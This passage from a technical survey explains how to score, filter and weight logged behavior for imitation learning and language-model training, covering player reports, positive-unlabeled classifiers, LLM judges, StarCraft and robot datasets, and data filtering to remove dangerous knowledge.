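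In 2022, Riot Games' *Dev: Making Behavioral Systems Matter More* stated that 5 percent of players are consistently disruptive and that the other 95 percent receive 86 percent of reports. A single report therefore raises the probability that a player is consistently disruptive from 5 percent to only 14 percent. The report may still be fair, because ordinary players sometimes lose their temper, but it is better evidence of how someone behaved in one match than of how they usually behave.

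A lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) describes a chat classifier that flagged many players whom nobody had reported.

Players can also abuse reports. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19 others. Making the game better for everyone was among the strongest motives in the survey, at 4.59 out of 5, while personal satisfaction or closure scored 3.10. But in the interviews, players mentioned revenge and looking for someone to blame after a defeat, and a few admitted reporting players who didn't deserve it. One called the system a bit of a joke because a few friends can report someone together without any evidence.

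This matters more when a game turns reports into a lasting score. In Dota 2, another team game, players have a behavior score and a communication score, each capped at 12,000. According to the developer, Valve, a low behavior score can affect access to ranked matches, and a low enough communication score mutes the player. Fragster's *Valve Admits It Made a Mistake and Adjusted the Dota 2 Reporting System* quotes Valve's admission that some reports had lowered behavior scores without corroborating evidence. One professional player regained more than 4,000 points after the correction, according to Dot Esports' *Valve Fixes Broken Dota 2 Behavior and Communication Scores*. Players can manipulate praise too. *The Fastest Way to Raise Your Behavior Score in Dota 2*, a guide for players, recommends silently trading commendations with teammates after a match.

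A game developer can check player reports against the log. According to Valve's announcement of a newer reporting system, reproduced by Hawk Live, the system considers whether the accused player destroyed their own items when assessing a report of sabotage. Valve also says that a larger volume of reports helps it identify and ignore players who report without cause. Checking reports against the log works best for offenses that leave a clear trace in the game data.

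### Comparison with trusted examples

If no usable outcome exists, researchers can collect a small set of trusted good records and train a classifier to distinguish them from the unlabeled rest. Records classified as trusted get high scores. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced ORIL, a method that trains such a classifier, uses its output as a reward for every situation in the log, and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

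Let $R(s)$ be the classifier's score for situation $s$, between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{D}_E$ the trusted set and $\mathcal{D}_U$ the unlabeled set. The ordinary loss is

$$L(R) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$$

The first term pushes the scores of trusted records toward 1, and the second pushes the scores of all unlabeled records toward 0, including the good ones. Suppose 30 percent of the unlabeled records are good and look exactly like the trusted ones. The classifier has to give both groups the same score $R$, and together they add $-\log R - 0.3 \log(1 - R)$ to the loss. This is lowest at $R = 1/1.3 \approx 0.77$, although the right score is 1.

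With unlimited data, this bias would lower the scores of good records but keep the records in the right order. A small trusted set causes a more serious problem because a large network can memorize it. The network then scores the trusted records 1 and everything else 0, so the hidden good records count as failures. This scoring minimizes the loss if no situation appears in both sets.

### The correction for hidden good records

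Positive-unlabeled learning corrects the loss without any labeled bad records. Let $\eta$ be the share of good records in the unlabeled set.

1. With labels for both kinds, the loss would be $\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log R(s)] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$.
2. The unlabeled set is a mixture, so its average loss is $\eta$ times the average over good records plus $1 - \eta$ times the average over bad ones. The term for bad records is therefore the unlabeled average minus the part due to good records:
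$$(1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[-\log(1 - R(s))] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1 - R(s))] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$$
3. The trusted set stands in for the good records, which gives a loss that can be computed from the two available sets:
$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1 - R(s))] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$$

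In the example with 30 percent good records, the last two terms cancel for the look-alikes, and their best score is 1.

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on a simulated robot arm with 8,000 episodes per task, 161 to 298 of them trusted. The table gives the average return of the resulting policies. The first column of results comes from scoring all trusted situations 1 and all unlabeled ones 0, with no classifier. The last column uses the same reinforcement learning method with the true rewards.

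| Task | Fixed scores of 1 and 0 | Classifier, ordinary loss | Classifier, corrected loss | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

The correction helped on three tasks and made almost no difference on the fourth. On insertion and sliding, using a classifier at all mattered much more than the correction. The team also protected every classifier in the table against memorizing by randomly altering the images during training and withholding half of the unlabeled data from the classifier.

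The correction requires a value for $\eta$, which is usually unknown. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout. That was probably too high for the robot arm, where roughly 24 percent of the unlabeled episodes were successful, although the share of good situations may differ from the share of good episodes. If $\eta$ is too high, the last term subtracts more than the hidden good records contributed, and the loss can fall without limit as the scores of good records approach 1. A flexible network can cause the same problem even if $\eta$ is right. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the difference between the last two terms with zero whenever it is negative.

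### Resemblance to the trusted set

The third step of the correction also assumes that the trusted records are a random sample of good behavior. This was true in the ORIL experiments because the team picked them at random from the successful episodes. In practice, a trusted set often comes from a few people working in one place, and the classifier may learn to recognize their habits or even the lighting. Żołna and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing classifiers that could use the first ten observations of an episode, before the robot had done anything meaningful, to tell the two sets apart. Replacing the correction with this penalty raised the return slightly on insertion (from 260 to 266) and sliding (from 214 to 224), but greatly lowered it on stacking (from 257 to 178).

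*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) deliberately trains a behavior discriminator to recognize one demonstrator's habits. The discriminator scores pairs of a situation and an action. Its negative examples are mismatched pairs, such as a situation from the trusted set combined with a random action or one from elsewhere. The method averages the scores over each trajectory, because one policy usually produces the whole trajectory, and several classifiers then vote on whether to accept it. The accepted trajectories become the trusted set for the next round of training, and the process repeats until the set stops changing.

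On data from a real robot lifting a cube, the discriminator distinguished the target expert's trajectories from those of other policies with 99.2 percent accuracy. Two standard forms of positive-unlabeled learning reached 69.4 and 64.8 percent. For a simulated four-legged robot, Wang and colleagues mixed data from two experts who performed about equally well but moved differently. The discriminator was 99.0 percent accurate, which here means that it rejected the second expert. Rejecting that expert suits their purpose, since a clone can fail if it averages two different styles, but it would be a serious error in a general measure of quality.

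Classifiers for web text work in a similar way, usually with one score per document. DCLM, a 2024 project on training data for language models, built its trusted set from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It used random web pages as negatives and did not correct for the good ones among them. DCLM kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring pages, so a bias that lowers the scores of good pages without changing the order of pages would do little harm. The choice of trusted set matters much more, because the classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble helpful explanations, and an excellent poem or court ruling may score poorly.

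### Examples of what to avoid

A set of known bad records gives the classifier something more useful to compare against. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use three sets: good, bad and unlabeled. For each pair of a situation and an action, let $g$ be its frequency in the good set divided by its frequency in the good and unlabeled sets combined, and let $b$ be the same ratio for the bad set. The score is

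$$\Psi = \log g - \alpha \log b$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the bad examples count. Classifiers can estimate both ratios, because for an ideal classifier trained with the ordinary loss, $R/(1 - R)$ equals the ratio of the two frequencies. Hoang and colleagues derive the score from an objective that keeps the learned behavior close to the good behavior and moves it away from the bad. They prove that if $\alpha$ is at most 1, the resulting problem is convex and therefore much easier to solve.

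An action that is twice as common in the good set as in the combined data scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on the first term. If it is also twice as common in the bad set, perhaps because the same person recorded both, the score falls to 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 0 at $\alpha = 1$. Bad examples can therefore cancel out features unrelated to quality if the good and bad sets share them. If one operator recorded all the good examples and another all the bad ones, the score will still partly reflect which operator recorded the action.

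### Judges

A judge rates records against written criteria, without needing an outcome or a set of good examples. This approach mainly assumes that the criteria describe what people want and that the judge can apply them. To build FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, its developers had the language model Llama 3 70B rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier on these ratings and used it to score the rest, because running the large model on billions of pages would have cost too much. The criteria emphasized grade-school and middle-school material, so a research article could score lower than a simple lesson. The classifier learns such preferences from the ratings and also makes errors that the large model didn't.

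Game companies also use automatic judges in place of player reports. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) draws on 207 million records from Call of Duty, each covering one player in one match. A commercial system called ToxMod analyzed the voice chat, and a record counted as toxic if the system flagged anything the player said. This score doesn't depend on whether anyone complained, but players who talk more are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless remark in a thousand, a polite player who spoke 20 times in a match would be marked toxic 2 percent of the time, and one who spoke 200 times, 18 percent. The score would also miss players who sabotage their team without speaking.

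A single number also doesn't show what went wrong. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) replaces it with a short text about each action, covering how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. The method has three stages.

1. A program with hand-written rules measures features such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, and picks a phrase for each part of the text.
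2. A small language model learns to predict these texts from the situation and action, using both expert and weaker demonstrations.
3. The policy learns to copy the expert. It also receives a penalty whenever its own action makes the expert's text less likely, according to the language model, than the expert's action does.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. On a task where a robot had to close a box, cloning the expert data alone succeeded 54.8 percent of the time, and adding the critiques raised this to 80.4 percent. On a task of pushing two blocks to their targets, success rose from 34.4 to 47.2 percent. The gains were small on several other tasks. The wording of the critiques did not always matter. A version that used plain categories for the three parts reached 82.0 percent on the box and 40.4 percent on the blocks. Reducing the critiques to a single reward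 gave 63.6 and 38.8 percent.

These critiques came from rules that people had written for each task, so the results show the value of detailed and accurate feedback more than a model's skill as a judge. Yang and colleagues separately tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, as a judge on the box task. It agreed with the rules on 51.8 percent of the descriptions of progress, 46.1 percent of the ratings of actions and 18.8 percent of the advice on movement. Cloning with its critiques succeeded 55.2 percent of the time, about the same as with no critiques, or with the rules' critiques assigned to the wrong actions (55.6 percent). Using a larger language model in the second stage raised this to 61.6 percent. Newer judges may do better, but this one had the most trouble with the most detailed feedback, on how a small movement should change.

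Even the rules were unreliable for single actions. In another test, Yang and colleagues removed the labels that showed which demonstrations came from the expert, and selected runs of actions that the rules rated as good. On a task of sweeping a block to a target, only 22.7 percent of the selected data came from the expert when they required two good ratings in a row, compared with 84.3 percent when they required ten. Stricter selection makes the scores more trustworthy but leaves fewer records to learn from.

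## Filtering: training only on behavior that scores well

The simplest way to use a quality score is to drop the records that score badly and clone the rest. The usual version, top-fraction filtering, ranks all records by score and keeps a chosen fraction $k$ from the top. The training loss stays the same, so the method works with any model and any source of scores.

If a filter keeps records of action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $P(\text{keep} \mid s, a)$, the ideal clone of the remaining data is

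$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{keep} \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)\, P(\text{keep} \mid s, b)}$$

An action's share therefore grows if its records pass the filter more often than average. In the example log of the team game, a clone trained on only the 51 wins helps 35.3 percent of the time, pushes on alone 47.1 percent and uses the map bug 17.6 percent. Its win rate rises from 51 to 55.9 percent. The gain is small because nearly half of the wins come from pushing on alone.

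The result also depends on granularity. The table compares filters that score matches, players and actions in the same log.

| What the filter keeps | Episodes left | Help | Push on alone | Map bug | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 51% |
| Winning matches | 51 | 35% | 47% | 18% | 56% |
| The group of players that wins more (newcomers) | 30 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
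| Actions with an above-average win rate | 40 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 68% |
| Matches without the bug | 90 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 47% |
| Winning matches without the bug | 42 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 49% |

Scoring actions by their average win rate works best if winning is the goal, because averaging removes most of the luck. But all three filters based on winning make the bug more common, and banning the bug gives a clone that wins less often than the players in the full log.

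### The cost of a noisy score

A filter selects records that were scored too high by mistake along with records that are good. To see how much this matters, suppose a record has true quality $q$ and score $s = q + e$, where $q$ and the error $e$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Quality and error contribute equally to it, so a record with score $s$ has an expected quality of $s/2$.
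2. The top fraction $k$ of a standard normal variable has the average $\lambda_k = \varphi(z_k)/k$. Here $z_k$ is the value that only a fraction $k$ exceeds, and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For the top 1 percent, $z_k = 2.33$ and $\lambda_k = 2.67$. This would be the average quality under perfect selection.
3. The best-scoring 1 percent have an average score of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.67 = 3.77$, and half of that is quality. Their average true quality is therefore 1.88.

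The other half of their score is luck, and only about 27 percent of the selected records are truly among the best 1 percent. At a looser threshold of 10 percent, the average quality is 1.24 with the noisy score and 1.75 with a perfect one. Tightening the threshold from 10 to 1 percent raises average quality by 0.64 with the noisy score and 0.91 with a perfect one, and discards nine tenths of the remaining data in both cases. Improving the score can help more than tightening the threshold. Averaging two scores with independent errors raises the average quality of the top 1 percent from 1.88 to 2.18.

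Assuming normally distributed scoring errors is fairly optimistic. If a judge occasionally gives bad behavior an enormous score, the very top of the ranking can consist mostly of such mistakes, and a stricter threshold then makes the selection worse.

### Lost coverage and lost recoveries

Coverage is the share of the behavior a learner needs that appears in the data. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) measure it by how many pairs of situation and action are missing from the data. They estimate that a StarCraft II player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in an Atari game, so even millions of matches cover very little of the game. A strict filter reduces coverage further.

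The records it drops may also be the ones that show how to recover from a mistake. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, call a robot dataset good if a policy trained on it stays close to the situations that the expert visits. For an expert $\pi_E$, a learned policy $\pi_A$ and a task of $H$ steps, they prove the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_A}, \rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H - t)\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^t_{\pi_A}}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s), \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

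where $\rho$ is the distribution of situations that a policy visits, and $\rho^t$ the same at step $t$. A difference from the expert at the first step counts $H$ times as much as one at the last step, because an early error has longer to grow. The differences also count in the situations that the *learner* reaches, while cloning only reduces them in situations that appear in the data.

Suppose weaker operators miss their first grasp in 20 of their 100 demonstrations, experts miss in 2 of theirs, and both groups back off and try again after each miss. Keeping only the experts' demonstrations removes 20 of the 22 examples of trying again. The learner will probably miss more often than the experts did, and will have only two examples of what to do next.

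Belkhale and colleagues found, however, that datasets with more varied situations did not always produce better policies. In several human datasets, less consistent actions in the same situation were associated with lower success. A filter can therefore help by making the data more consistent, even if every demonstration it drops was a success.

### Robot operators of different skill

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on every combination of the better, okay and worse operators in their 2021 robomimic data, so their results can be used to test filtering by demonstrator. The table gives success rates for fitting the square nut onto the rod. The last row comes from a separate set of demonstrations by one experienced operator.

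| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

For plain cloning, training on only the better operators beat using all six by 6 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. For the model with a memory of earlier steps, the same filter lowered performance by 12 points. One plausible reason is that such a model can partly identify which style of demonstration it is continuing, so it doesn't have to average the styles. The effect of filtering also depends on the task. On the easier task of moving a can, plain cloning reached 83.3 percent with only the better operators, 86.0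 percent with all six, and 90.7 percent with all but the worse two.

So whether to filter depended on the learner as much as on the data. Judging by the last row, collecting 200 consistent expert demonstrations would probably have been better than any selection from the 300 mixed ones, but someone who only has an existing log can't collect new ones.

### StarCraft II players of different rating

Mathieu and colleagues had far more data. About 20 million StarCraft II replays are public, and nearly 5 million came from the game versions they chose. They kept only the top 22 percent of players, those with a matchmaking rating above 3500 on a scale from 0 to roughly 7000. This left 1.4 million games, or about 2.8 million episodes when each player's side counts separately. They then trained models to imitate smaller selections from this set and measured how often each model beat the strongest built-in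 opponent that plays by the rules.

| Training data | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Ratings above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Wins by players rated above 6000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| Ratings above 3500, then wins by players rated above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on episodes from better players produced worse models, probably because there were too few episodes. In a separate test, training on a tenth of all the episodes worked almost as well as training on all of them, but smaller sets did much worse. Episodes from players above 6000 make up only 2.3 percent of the total. At the team's usual training length, training goes through the full set about three times and the smallest set more than 200 times, which encourages memorization.

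The last row of the table shows a way to get both coverage and quality. The model first trained on games from everyone above 3500, then briefly, in smaller steps, on the best games. This is called fine-tuning. The model has less to learn from the strictly filtered games because it can already play and only has to shift toward how the best players do it.

These results come from only one model per setting, which was all Mathieu and colleagues had the resources to train. Their models also received the player's rating as an input, so the 84 percent model was not a plain clone and could already imitate its strongest players when given a high rating. Even the largest dataset left out the lower 78 percent of players, so the experiment did not test whether that first cut helped.

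### What a web filter removes

Developers of language models filter web text in the same way, usually with a classifier that compares each page with a trusted set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that finding pages like the trusted ones is at most part of why this works.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using five trusted sets and many values of $k$. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. With a trusted set of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected pages were too specialized. The models' loss when predicting the trusted text itself followed a different pattern. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy's own questions, it first fell and then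 rose as the filter became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

The explanation lies in the frequency ratio that the classifier estimates:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

A page ranks high if pages of its kind are much more common in the trusted set than on the web. Suppose worked explanations make up 10 percent of the trusted set and 5 percent of the web, while chemistry problems make up 1 percent of the trusted set and 0.1 percent of the web. The ratio is 2 for explanations and 10 for chemistry problems, so a strict filter keeps the chemistry problems and drops the explanations, even though explanations are ten times as common in the trusted set. As the filter gets stricter, the selected pages become less like the web, and after a point they also become less like most of the trusted set.

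Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one trusted set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions on the highest-scoring part and sharply worsened them on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the science questions, which explains how the models could do better on those questions while getting worse at predicting the trusted set as a whole. A competing method picks web pages to match the trusted set. Models trained on those pages predicted the trusted set better but did worse on the science questions, unless those questions were the trusted set.

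They also report that filtered data can beat the trusted data itself. They first used a filter to select the top 20 percent of the web and treated that as a new, very large trusted set. They trained a second filter to recognize this set and used it to select the top 1 percent of the web. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for one trained on the new trusted set. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the "trusted" set was itself loosely filtered web text. The test came close to comparing a strict filter with a loose one, and strict filters had already done better in the other tests.

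Another experiment casts doubt on the classifier's score as a general measure of quality. When Nait Saada and colleagues damaged documents by shuffling their words, training on cleaner text usually also improved predictions on the more damaged text. Sorting documents by the classifier's score did not produce this pattern, which suggests that the score partly reflects topic and style. The researchers recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a very small top-scoring subset.

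Their experiments always left enough text to train without repeating any, so they did not measure the effect of losing data, which hurt the StarCraft models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) instead tests whether filtering is necessary at all when a developer has plenty of computing power but too little data. It cites anecdotal evidence that looser filters suit larger computing budgets. It also found no large amounts of the most harmful kind of text in its web data, such as false statements that look exactly like good writing. Merely useless text may do little damage to a large model that has enough other text to learn from.

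### Filtering to keep harmful material out

Developers also filter to stop a model from learning something dangerous. This filtering succeeds if the model cannot do certain things. Wrongly dropping a good record rarely matters when there are plenty of others, but each dangerous record left in the data may teach the model what it was not supposed to learn. Developers therefore often accept the loss of many harmless records.

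Filtering can discard far more harmless data than harmful data. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote hateful sentences and used a language model to measure how likely each was to follow a given web page. They proposed removing the pages these sentences were most likely to follow. Human readers judged 9.43 percent of these pages harmful and 83.16 percent harmless. Another 5.86 percent described or argued against hateful views. Of the pages to be kept, 0.66 percent were harmful. The team then chose a threshold that removed only 3.7 percent of the data. Models trained on the remaining data produced less toxic text than models trained on everything, but did slightly worse on standard language tests.

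O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text by the knowledge it contained instead of its tone. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing biology text that could help someone build a weapon. A keyword list flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. The strong version of the filter dropped every flagged document. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and dropped about half of them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training computation.

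On the harder form of the test, where the model does not see the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did not get noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. More surprisingly, they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. That is over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist. This matters for models with public weights, since anyone can retrain them.

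The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was included in the question. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or in combination, withstood both further training and such passages at once. They also point out that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, although suitable text may be expensive to assemble.

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore scored individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. They compared this with document filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

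- Effect on medical knowledge. For the largest model, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one's medical predictions with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both gaps grew with the size of the model.
- Effect on other knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. Scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.
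- Resistance to retraining. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase it. For document filtering, the factor was 1.5.

Errors in the scores reduced these effects. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. Rathi and Radford found that a lower threshold, which removes more tokens, both wanted and unwanted, can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn the wanted material from what remains. This reverses the earlier advice about strict thresholds because the aim here is to catch nearly everything bad.

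*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having that material. It also warns that experiments with training data are expensive and slow to give results.

### Does a model need to have seen bad behavior?

A common objection to filtering out harmful data is that a model must know what bad behavior looks like to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the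 model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after the main training | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
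| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, training on the abusive 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as expected of a model that imitates its data. With every treatment, the model trained on the posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. Li and colleagues think the posts gave the model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which steering could suppress without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from that model's internal activity, which supports their explanation. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, since it left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the model trained on the posts more than the other one.

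With steering, toxicity was lowest when abusive text made up 10 percent of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. The models were small, and 10 percent is far more abuse than most web collections contain, so the best share for a large model could be quite different.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own results. A model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and those facts appear in few documents, so removing the documents works. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and a model can compose rude text from ordinary words, so a filter cannot remove the ability and may only remove what the model would need to recognize rudeness. This is a hypothesis, but other evidence is consistent with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower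 behaviors. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that unsafe training images strongly affected how often image generators produced nudity, but hardly affected hateful content or self-harm, which depend more on context.

Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the task poorly and also refused many ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging whether familiar words are abusive. However, the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them answer questions in one branch and refuse in the other.

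The same distinction applies to game logs. The location of a map bug is a specific fact, and a model that never sees it in the data may not find it. An insult needs only common words, so the model could still produce one even if every insult were removed from the chat. Removing the insults would also remove the replies of players who kept their temper.

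## Weighting: letting better behavior count for more

Weighting keeps the records a filter would drop, but lets records with higher scores count for more in training. Game and robot researchers usually base the weights on advantages, and developers of language models weight pretraining text too. Weighted cloning minimizes

$$-\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} w(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Let $\bar w(s,a)$ be the average weight of the records in which someone took action $a$ in situation $s$. Ideally, weighting produces a policy proportional to $\bar\pi(a \mid s)\, \bar w(s,a)$. Filtering is the case where every weight is 0 or 1, so $\bar w(s,a)$ is the probability that the filter keeps a record of $a$ in $s$.

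### The exponential weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive a widely used weight from one problem: find the policy that raises expected advantage the most while staying close to the logged behavior. In a single situation, the policy should maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, A(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi)$$

The temperature $\beta$ is the price of departing from the log. The solution takes three steps.

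1. Define a candidate policy that multiplies each logged probability by an exponential factor,
$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\bar\pi(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \bar\pi(b)\, e^{A(b)/\beta}$$
2. Solve this for the advantage, which gives $A(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\bar\pi(a)} + \beta \log Z$, and put it into the objective. The terms with $\bar\pi$ cancel, leaving $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.
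3. The first term is fixed, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Cloning the log with weights $w = e^{A/\beta}$ therefore produces the best compromise between advantage and closeness to the data. The derivation uses the situations in the log, although a changed policy will reach different ones. Staying close to the data keeps the error from this mismatch small.

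An older method, reward-weighted regression, used the return in the exponent instead of the advantage. This would make no difference to a learner that could treat every situation separately, because a situation's average return cancels out in $Z$. But a real network has to share its capacity between situations, and weighting by return makes it concentrate on easy ones, where even bad actions lead to high returns. Peng and colleagues found that subtracting the average return improved results considerably.

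### The worked example at different temperatures

In the example log of the team game, the advantages are +0.09 for helping, −0.11 for pushing on alone and +0.39 for using the map bug. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are $e^{0.9} = 2.46$, $e^{-1.1} = 0.33$ and $e^{3.9} = 49.4$. Multiplying these weights by the logged shares of 30, 60 and 10 percent and rescaling gives a policy that helps 12.6 percent of the time, pushes on alone 3.4 percent and uses the bug 84.0 percent.

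| Temperature | Help | Push on alone | Map bug | Win rate | Effective episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain clone) | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 32.4% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 53.8% | 97 |
| 0.3 | 34.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 62.3% | 65 |
| 0.1 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 10 |

As the temperature falls, an action becomes more common as long as its win rate is above the policy's overall win rate. Helping becomes more common at first, then less common once the policy wins more than 60 percent of its matches. After that, only using the bug becomes more common. Strong optimization of the match result therefore selects the exploit, even though nine in ten players never used it.

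If a referee instead counts every win with the bug as a loss, the log's average drops to 0.42. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy then helps 79 percent of the time, pushes on 21 percent of the time and almost never uses the bug. It wins 56 percent of its matches, compared with 49 percent for a policy cloned from matches won without the bug.

As with filtering, the scores need to average out luck. If each episode's weight comes from its own result, then at temperature 0.1 a win gets a weight of 134 and a loss gets 0.006, so the policy is nearly the same as one cloned from the winning matches alone. A value function, a network trained to predict returns, reduces this problem by averaging over similar situations. Some shortcuts bring the problem back. For example, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) estimates an action's advantage by comparing the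 predicted value before and after it, and notes that this wrongly credits the action for chance events.

### Weights that use too little or too much of the data

The table's last column, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a standard measure of how many equally weighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones. At low temperatures, the ten bug episodes provide nearly all the training signal. Practitioners often cap the weights to prevent this. At temperature 0.1, a cap of 10 would reduce the bug episodes' share from 84 to 52 percent.

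Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that strong weights caused severe overfitting on a small dataset. They also describe how the method can revert to plain cloning. An exponential weight is always positive, so training always makes the logged action more likely. If a situation appears only once in the log, as is usual with continuous robot movements, a large network can minimize the loss by memorizing the logged action, whether good or bad.

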